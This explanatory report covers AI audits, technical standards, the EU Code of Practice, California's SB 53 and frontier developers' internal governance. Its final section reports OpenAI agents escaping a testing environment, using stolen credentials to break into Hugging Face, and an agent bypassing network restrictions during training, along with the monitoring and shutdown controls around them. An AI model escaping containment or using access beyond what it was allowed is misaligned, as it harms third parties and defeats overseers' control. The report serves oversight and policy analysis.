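# Third-party audits, professional standards and tiered regulation for AI: how they work and what they can achieve

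## What standards, audits and tiered rules are, and how they are meant to lower risk

Standards, third-party audits and tiered regulation are tools for lowering the risks of a technology whose makers know far more about it than anyone else. A standard is a written requirement for a product or an organisation. A third-party audit is a check against stated criteria by a body independent of both the company and its customers. Tiered regulation imposes heavier legal duties where the risk is higher. Outside checks are routine in banking, aviation and nuclear power, but in artificial intelligence they are new and mostly voluntary for developers.

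### Frontier developers and the FLOP

The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers usually prefer something they can count, such as computing power, revenue or spending. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

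That number counts FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach 10^26. The total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. It is rough because a model's ability can depend on more than scale. Brundage and colleagues note that developers also get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and a count of training operations leaves that out.

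### Why a developer's own word is not enough

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. One reason for third-party review is that, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) observe in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, only the people who carry out the framework really know whether the company is following it. Customers, governments and rival companies don't know, and often the company's own directors and staff who work on something else don't either.

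The other reason is that many of the possible harms fall on people who neither built the model nor bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as an ordinary market failure, in which a company that pays only part of the cost of an accident has too little reason to prevent it, especially when the damage is diffuse, slow or hard to trace.

Frontier AI developers are hard for outsiders to observe and partly shielded from the consequences of their mistakes, and the combination creates risk. A developer that bore all the consequences would have good reason to be careful even if nobody were watching, and buyers, courts and regulators could push back against one that bore few of them if they could see what it was doing. Brundage and colleagues describe how these conditions, together with competition to release first, put pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their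 questions or sign off early. They add that careful developers pay for precautions that careless ones can advertise without taking, so buyers who cannot tell the two apart will not reward the careful ones.

It helps when companies publish more, but some of what matters, such as how a safeguard works or how the company protects its model from theft, would be useful to attackers, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Companies also choose how to present what they publish. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes California's expert advisers on the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding even though the evidence was available. The advisers' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), adopts the motto "trust but verify", meaning that the company still manages its risks and somebody else checks its work.

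There is some evidence that outside testers find safety problems. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and at CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, found problems before several releases, and the developers then fixed them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of those problems the companies would have caught themselves.

Outside checks also carry risks. Every reviewer is one more person who might leak or steal information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also cite an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach data stored by the bank Capital One, and they warn that an inaccurate review creates a false sense of security. These objections mainly concern how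 to run a check. They would justify having no check only if no arrangement could keep secrets safe and findings sound, and banks and cloud providers regularly hire outside reviewers even though they have a lot to lose.

### The four-link chain

Because an audit does not itself change a model, any protection it gives depends on four steps: a standard sets requirements, someone gathers evidence, an auditor judges the evidence against the standard, and a consequence follows.

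Suppose a company called Corvid is about to release a model that is good at chemistry. The standard requires the model to refuse at least 99% of requests for help making nerve agents. Testers give it 1,000 such requests, and it helps with 40. The auditor compares the 96% refusal rate with the required 99% and reports a failure. The regulator forbids the release until Corvid fixes the model.

If any one of the four links is missing, the audit makes the public no safer, even when the other three are sound. Without a standard, Corvid can announce that its model is 96% safe, and nobody can call that a failure. If Corvid admits no testers and hands over only a summary, the auditor has no evidence beyond the company's own account. Without an independent judge, Corvid's product team can look at the 40 answers a week before launch and decide that none of them was really dangerous. And if failure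 has no consequence, Corvid can release the model three days after the auditor reports it. The public may even be worse off if people take the audit as reassurance.

Every one of these gaps has a counterpart in the AI industry of late 2026. On the standard, Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that none yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves. On evidence, OpenAI announced in November that four outside research groups would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went through the terms: one group, Apollo Research, gets four months inside the company, but OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security or intellectual property and picks the staff whom Apollo can interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is no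 neutral party, but the terms it cites come from the announcements themselves.)

Judging the evidence can go wrong even when there is plenty of it. Three outside researchers investigated a security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

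The consequence is the link that people most often take for granted. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation in Washington, found that nearly all the goals people set for audits and similar exercises rested on an unstated assumption that the findings would somehow move a company to act. Bogen has since said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast: *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Such tools can be commercial as well as legal. If they learn of the result, an insurer can raise a premium and a customer can stop buying.

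### Evaluation, audit, certification, licensing, inspection

People use these words loosely, and a law that confuses them may buy the wrong thing.

In an *evaluation*, testers measure something about a model, such as how often it gives dangerous help. Corvid's 1,000 requests were an example. The result is meant to be a fact about the model, but CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses how hard it is to build evaluations that measure what the assessors want to measure.

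An *audit* examines a company's records, staff and decisions as well as its models. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, defines auditing as determining how far an organisation or product meets specified requirements. Somebody therefore has to set those requirements before the audit begins. By that definition, even a thorough team is not auditing a developer if it examines the developer without prior criteria.

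Evaluation and audit correspond roughly to the second and third links of the chain, and there is disagreement about whether the same people should do both. Brundage and colleagues combine the two. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, finds this odd and cites their paper as an example. Buck argues that producing facts and weighing evidence take different skills, and that outsiders need to produce only a small part of the facts themselves. If Buck is right, a government could approve specialist testing laboratories and general auditors separately, without waiting for firms that can do everything.

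*Certification* is the formal statement that may follow an audit. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from what was then the international forum of accreditation bodies, gives the ISO/IEC definition, "third-party attestation". A certificate is public evidence that its holder passed, while an audit can also end in a negative finding. Certificates for AI go out of date quickly because developers change their systems all the time, and Brundage and colleagues think that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

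*Licensing* is permission from the state, without which the activity is unlawful. A company can operate without certification, but not without a required licence. Governments can license the developer, the model or the auditor, and proposals often confuse the three. Several American proposals concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists others that would have a government body approve each system before release, which is much closer to licensing the model.

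Officials carry out a *government inspection* and have legal powers to enter premises and demand documents, while an auditor working under a contract sees only what the contract allows.

"Third-party" also has a stricter meaning than in casual use. The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies a check by who controls it, so a consultant whom a company hires and controls is carrying out a *first-party* check, even though the consultant works for somebody else.

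### Compliance and adequacy

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what its safety framework or the law requires. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether those measures are good enough. The same company can pass one and fail the other without either auditor being wrong. Homewood and colleagues draw this distinction, though they call voluntary checks "reviews" and keep "audit" for more formal work, typically against a legal duty.

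Suppose that Corvid's framework promises only that a senior manager will "consider chemical risks" before each release. Once a manager has considered them and signed a form, Corvid can release the model with its 40 dangerous answers and still comply fully with its framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold companies to outside standards and good industry practice as well as to their own claims, because a company can always make its claims trivial. The law does not necessarily prevent trivial claims. The California Legislature requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and make no materially false statement about following it, but lets them choose most of its contents.

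Compliance audits are still useful. A company that expects one is more likely to do what it promised, and Homewood and colleagues point to research in which employees told reviewers about failures that they had kept from senior management. A compliance audit's findings are also relatively hard to dispute, at least where the promise was specific. The public cares about whether a company's measures are adequate, but judging that requires a view on which dangers are realistic and how much risk is tolerable, and experts disagree on both. Until there is an agreed standard, an adequacy assessment is largely the assessor's opinion, which the company can dispute. A regime that relies on compliance audits alone therefore needs demanding rules from some other source.

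### Tiers and triggers

A tier is a class of companies or systems that carry the same legal duties. A trigger is a measurable condition that moves a company or system into a stricter tier or makes a rule apply. California's statute uses both. The threshold of 10^26 operations brings a developer under the law, and annual revenue above $500 million makes it a "large" developer with additional duties, including the published framework. Tiered rules are meant to put the burden on companies whose systems pose the danger and to spare small companies that could not bear it.

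Some rules apply as soon as a company is covered by the law. A frontier developer in California, for example, must never make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, whatever its models can do. Other rules apply only after something happens. An if-then commitment requires safeguards Y to be in place if a model shows capability X. Corvid might promise to restrict a model to a short list of vetted laboratories once the model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent.

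Conditional rules are attractive because they ease what Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. With a conditional rule, legislators can agree on the response in advance and impose the burden only if the danger appears. A permanent rule burdens companies all the time, including those whose models are harmless, but it works even if nobody detects the danger.

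The weak point of a conditional rule is detecting when its condition has been met. Someone has to measure capability X, and if the developer does it, any reason to distrust the developer's claims is also a reason to distrust the measurement. The measurement may also come too late. Buck expects the risks to look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe, which would leave little time to get safeguards working after the trigger is reached. Setting the trigger lower would allow more time, but the rule would then apply to more models that pose no danger.

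### Company, nation and between nations

A company can write its own framework and hire an outsider to check it. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reported that six American technology companies promised the White House in December 2026 to take on an external auditor by the end of that month. A nation can make these steps compulsory, through statutes like those of California and the European Union or through standing inspectors like those nuclear regulators employ. Governments can also agree with each other on common limits and a way to verify them. Brundage and colleagues suggest using independent auditors as go-betweens, because they doubt that rival states would open their laboratories to each other.

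## Writing the standard: what technical standards and codes of practice can settle

The first step is to write a standard, and standards differ in what a certificate against them shows. For nearly all existing AI standards, it shows that a company has the right procedures. Another kind of standard would let a certificate show that a model stays below a measured limit.

### What a pass proves

Cement shows how these types of standard differ. One European standard is a test method for measuring strength by crushing a sample of hardened cement. Another sets performance limits by strength class, so class 42.5 cement must reach at least 42.5 megapascals after 28 days. A management-system standard would cover how the cement company is run, including who is responsible for quality, what records the firm keeps and how it handles complaints.

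The best-known management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023. To get a certificate, a company has to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess its risks and correct what goes wrong. It selects many of its detailed controls from a list. According to Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, the certificate gives assurance about the organisation and the way it manages AI. It gives no figure for any model, so Corvid, the imaginary developer whose model helped with nerve agents, could hold one. (The three work for BSI, which sells certification against this standard and has services to sell around its European successor too.)

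ISO and the European Union's AI Act also define "risk" differently. ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own, although ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider effects on other people. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. The European Commission considered whether companies could use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the Act's quality-management requirement. It found that the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system, and ruled the standard unsuitable.

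A risk framework is looser still. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies adopt the suggestions that fit them. The framework has no pass mark and NIST issues no certificate, so customers learn little when a company advertises its "alignment" with it. Its main use has been as a shared vocabulary and as a document for legislators to cite.

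Other standards list safeguards that an auditor can check one by one. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has such a standard for AI security. It contains 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026).

Test methods have come more slowly. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, reports 44 published standards from the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI and 48 in development. The published ones include the management-system standard and a series on the robustness of neural networks. The general series on testing AI and the guidance on risks in generative AI were still in development in July 2026. No title on the sheet concerns limits on the capabilities of frontier models.

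### One requirement, written twice

Suppose that Corvid's next model is good at biology, and a regulator wants to be sure that it won't help anyone make a biological weapon. A process rule might read:

> Before release, the developer shall test whether the model can help with biological weapons, using qualified people who did not build it. The developer shall record the methods and results, and a named executive shall decide in writing whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

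A performance rule might read:

> With its safeguards on, the model shall give usable help with fewer than 1% of requests drawn from a set that the testing body keeps secret.

To check the process rule, an auditor uses Corvid's records to establish whether the tests finished before the release date, whether the testers had the right training, whether the raw logs match the report, and whether the executive had seen the results before signing. Two auditors would mostly reach the same answers, and neither would need to know much biology. But Corvid can pass with a weak test. It can ask forty textbook questions, record that the model answered them all, and have the executive declare the risk acceptable because the textbook is in every library. The auditor may find this absurd but has no grounds under the rule to fail Corvid.

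Under the performance rule, the auditor can run the requests instead of reviewing paperwork. Corvid may meet the limit by any method, such as filtering answers, retraining the model or removing dangerous material from the training data. The set of requests has to stay secret because Corvid could otherwise train the model to refuse those exact requests.

The size of the set limits how low a failure rate the test can support. If the model refuses all of 100 requests, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A claim of less than 1% requires about 300 refusals without a failure, and a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. An expert also has to judge every doubtful answer.

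Even an accurate failure rate for the average request may be a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker. If a model fails once in a hundred tries, and each try is independent, a person who rephrases the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one usable answer. A better rule would fix the attackers' effort, for example by giving a skilled team 200 hours to break the safeguards. Someone would still have to decide what result is good enough, and nobody has a well-founded number for that.

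The European Commission's checklist for reviewing European standards generally favours performance rules. According to the Commission, tests should be reproducible, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. Yet the draft European standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is a process standard. It requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, so two companies could set very different limits and both comply.

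There is a fair reason for that, since the draft has to cover both recruitment software and medical devices, and no single number would suit both. How much danger the public should accept is also a political question, which a committee of technical experts has little standing to decide. But if the legislature and the regulator don't decide it either, the company does. Even without a full performance rule, a regulator can strengthen the process rule by requiring a minimum amount of testing and having an outsider approve the test plan, which would rule out a test like Corvid's forty questions.

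### How a voluntary text gains legal force

A standard is binding only when a law, contract or insurance policy attaches consequences to not following it. The simplest way to do this is to refer to standards in a statute. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into their safety frameworks. It doesn't specify which standards, so developers have wide discretion to choose.

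Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers companies a form of safe harbour for following a risk framework. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to the NIST framework, or with another recognised risk framework. The statute refers to the most recent version of the profile, which keeps the law current but also lets a federal agency change the effect of Texas law by revising a document. A statute that names a dated edition avoids this problem but becomes outdated when the standard is revised.

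The European method has more steps. The Commission sends a request to a recognised standards body, usually CEN or CENELEC, two linked organisations whose members are national standards bodies. A committee writes a draft, the public comments, the members vote and the organisations publish the text. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, companies that follow the standard have a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities treat them as complying with the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may still use a different method, but it then has to show for itself that the method meets those requirements.

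Companies gain a legal benefit from following a standard only after the Commission has cited it. CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management for the AI Act, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. The presumption it gives covers only Article 17 of the Act, the duty to have a quality-management system, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A company that fully follows EN 18286 therefore has no presumption that its product is accurate or secure. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

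A safe harbour can do more for a company than a presumption, because it may spare the company a penalty or liability even after it has broken the law. If the standard behind it is weak, the people harmed may bear the losses. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for auditors and good-faith safety researchers, provided that the auditors follow established best practice and the safe harbours create no gap in liability.

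Governments can also require audits when they buy AI systems. Brundage and colleagues want them to write these requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest for uses such as health and defence. Insurers could likewise ask for an audit before they cover a developer, but only if they offer cover at all, and some have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to quickly approve or reject these requests, and to insist that frontier developers who sell to them carry explicit cover. Neither method would affect a developer that can do without government contracts and insurance.

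### The European standards and why they are late

The Commission first asked in 2023 for AI standards to support the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Euronews (2025) reported that the standards were due by August 2025. By early December 2026 the Commission had cited one, EN 18286. The risk-management draft was due to go out for public comment on 12 February 2025 but went out on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists its publication for 30 March 2027. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft also went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

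The original timetable was hardly realistic. A European standard takes about six years on average, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), and the Commission had allowed little more than two. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith adds that in some areas the Commission requested standards where there was no state of the art to write down. The committee also had to reach consensus among hundreds of experts from 35 countries. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith calls its structure the largest and most inclusive anyone in the field has seen. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved time on quality management, but the Commission had ruled it out. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, six months before the deadline, they still found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way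 the standards fitted together.

Delays like this are common. Smith notes that the European cement standard has been under revision for more than a decade, and suggests that AI is harder to standardize than cement. When a cybersecurity standard for radio equipment was late, nearly all the manufacturers concerned had to plan for expensive outside assessment because they had no standard to assess themselves against.

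In October 2025 the two organisations adopted a package of measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional, to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported that a draft approved in the vote after public comment could be published without the usual final vote. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The package has not been enough to meet the new target for risk management, at least.

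An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals give the late standards as one reason, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The legislators wisely chose fixed dates instead of making the duties wait for the standards. Otherwise, a slow standards committee could have postponed the law indefinitely, and any member who disliked the law would have had a reason to delay.

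### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

None of this helps much with frontier models. Any AI provider can use EN 18286, but Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess only about 47% of its clauses at a company outside the high-risk class. The rest need reinterpretation or lose their meaning. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission between autumn 2024 and July 2025.

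The Code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments for developers whose models carry systemic risk, as the Act defines it. A signatory writes a safety framework, then identifies and analyses the risks of each model. Every analysis covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, puts safeguards and security in place, sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office and reports serious incidents. Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. It was open enough to interpretation that the Commission published a separate legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

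Like the draft risk-management standard, the Code mostly prescribes a process. The company defines its own risk levels and criteria for accepting them, and has to justify both to the AI Office.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary and brings a smaller legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. A developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists, but the Code creates no presumption of conformity. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it fulfils them.

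The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A signatory may skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds no evaluators must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

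The second exception is more worrying because qualified evaluators are scarce, and a company can make them scarcer by offering terms that few would accept. Even when outside evaluators are used, they assess the model, and the company remains largely responsible for checking whether it has kept to its own framework.

The AI Office can now find out how developers have used these provisions. On 29 August 2026, four weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, it sent its first formal requests for information, including a set on independent external evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for ignoring or misleading the office at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has not named the companies that received the requests.

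### Industry influence, ageing and missing measurements

Companies have the most AI expertise and the most money to send people to committees, so critics expect standards to favour them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the AI committee and that the public had a right to know who the experts worked for.

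The European Commission replied that the work needs industry expertise, and that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts in a March 2025 questionnaire. It also helps fund consumer and trade union participation in standards work of all kinds, with yearly grants averaging €1.37 million to the consumer association ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions. ANEC helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

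These figures offer limited reassurance. The Commission admits that it holds no official statistics on who the experts represent. The complaint was partly about consultants who don't disclose their clients, and the "independents" may include such consultants. A head count also doesn't measure influence. The environmental coalition ECOS has a seat, for instance, but by the Commission's account it seems only to follow the work. The committee's code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who the others are and whom they work for, so outsiders cannot check whether the claim of capture is true. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and said that the Commission meaningfully reviews each standard before approving it, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. Publishing the experts' employers and clients would take little effort and would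 let outsiders check whether the drafts favour those organisations.

A harder problem is that standards go out of date. An average European standard takes about six years to write, and by then newer models will long since have overtaken those that were at the frontier when the work began. Prompt Media reported that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average to four years and to let companies rely on some interim results before a standard is complete. Four years is still far too long to spend writing a list of dangerous requests or setting a pass mark.

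The slow procedure for writing standards may still work for the duties to test before release, use outsiders and keep the logs, since these duties depend little on what models can do. That suggests using it for these lasting duties and having a technical agency issue the threat lists, test sets and limits, which it can replace within weeks. The Code of Practice took less than a year to write, so faster procedures are possible. Giving this work to an agency leaves less time for consultation and gives the agency more power, which it needs capable staff to use.

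Drafting standards faster does not help when nobody knows how to measure the danger. Testers cannot run the experiment that would settle whether a model enables a biological attack, so they use substitutes, such as exam questions or trials in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. They must then judge what the results imply about a real attack. Setting a precise limit on scores from a poor substitute could do harm, because developers would work to improve the score and the public would mistake a good score for safety.

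A standard can deal with this by placing the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to treat the model as dangerous unless the evidence rules the danger out. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons. An auditor can check compliance without a perfect test by asking whether the evidence is strong enough to lift the safeguards. The rule will sometimes require safeguards for a harmless model, which gives the developer a good reason to pay for better measurements.

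## What a company must organise inside itself

A developer that has to prove its model is safe enough needs some employees to produce the evidence and others who are free to challenge it. Outside auditors rely on both groups. Auditors come for weeks or months, while models train around the clock, so most of what they read is records that staff made at the time, such as test reports, alert logs and minutes. Even a good auditor will find little if nobody kept records, or if the people who kept them were afraid of their managers.

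### From the safety framework to the boardroom

An auditor can find what the company has promised in its safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three developers set conditions for halting development or release and specified when they would test their models. They promised less about oversight by boards or third parties, saying only that they intended to explore it.

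A framework should also specify who makes decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders may sometimes be right to overrule the safety group, but an auditor should ask for a list of the times they have done so.

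In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the legal requirements of California and the European Union. OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. California requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under its statute, so a promise in the newer document may have legal force that the same promise in the older one lacks. A cautious company lawyer would therefore keep the most demanding promises out of the newer document. The newer document's risk procedures apply to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally. It isn't clear that they cover training and testing, where the company's most serious incidents of 2026 happened. An auditor's contract should therefore name both documents.

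Besides writing the framework, a company must decide who checks its safeguards and whom they report to. Suppose that Corvid, the imaginary developer, has put a filter on its chemistry model. One team runs the filter, and a separate team reads a few hundred conversations a week, looking for requests that the filter should have blocked. The second team discovers that somebody switched the filter off for a large customer eleven days earlier. If that team reports to the head of product, who promised the customer a faster service, the discovery may go no further. If it reports to a committee of directors who hold no management job, they can ask why nobody noticed for eleven days, and the auditor can check the minutes to see whether they asked.

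Staff also need a way round this arrangement for the times when the checking team or the committee is itself the problem.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies promised President Trump that they would build roughly this structure. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, and the National Law Review notes that it provides for no penalties, supervising agency or government certificate.

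The accord itself had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (CNA, 2026; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | What each company promised | Dates set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
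| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord lets the company choose its auditor. It contains no rules on an auditor's qualifications or independence, and Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

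It also specifies little about what the auditor should check against. The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are intended to operate. In practice this is a compliance audit, which a company can pass by setting itself undemanding standards. The deadlines add to the problem, because each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist. An auditor hired that early could help to improve the drafts, but would then be auditing rules that it had helped to write.

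Stan points out that the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Companies have no duty to publish the results, and the accord doesn't prescribe what a board committee must do with a bad report. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, suggests that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that breaks them. That could work for a missed deadline, but it would be much harder with the promise of "robust" controls, and Cato itself asks who would decide whether they were robust. Cato also worries that an administration could use such a loose text to punish companies it dislikes.

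The commitments cover only the six companies that signed them, which leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and any developer founded later.

### OpenAI's controls in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI has described its internal controls in unusual detail, largely because they failed publicly. In July its agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

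OpenAI also wrote new rules for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert pointed to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false. If they could not, they were expected to pause the activity.

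The rules were tested on 20 September, when an agent in training got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. But the automatic stop failed, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If the August rule covered this alert, they were about two hours late. An auditor could establish that from the times of the alert and the shutdown, without judging how dangerous the model was.

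OpenAI had a safety case for the run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Writing it down did not stop the agent, but it let staff see at once which part of the argument had failed and which other runs depended on it. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

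During the pause the company published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, with guidelines for what should happen before a reinforcement-learning run starts or continues. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it.
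3. Senior leaders review the file, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research. Each of them can veto the run.
4. If a priority alert goes unacknowledged for too long during training, the run pauses automatically.

The board committee can see the safety cases, and auditors are to get enough access to verify them. Senior leaders answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

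The veto is the most important change. Under the 2025 framework the leaders could reject the safety group's advice, whereas under the guidelines the head of safety alone can stop a run. The company's leaders presumably still choose the head of safety, so the strength of the veto depends on how secure that person's job is. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment, either inside or outside the company, and OpenAI says that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are an aspiration.

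Later changes filled some of the gaps. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a staged review, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. For frontier research, it also blocks every request if it breaks down, which is the right way for such a system to fail. The staged review is less firm about oversight, because decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and an auditor would want to know which ones were.

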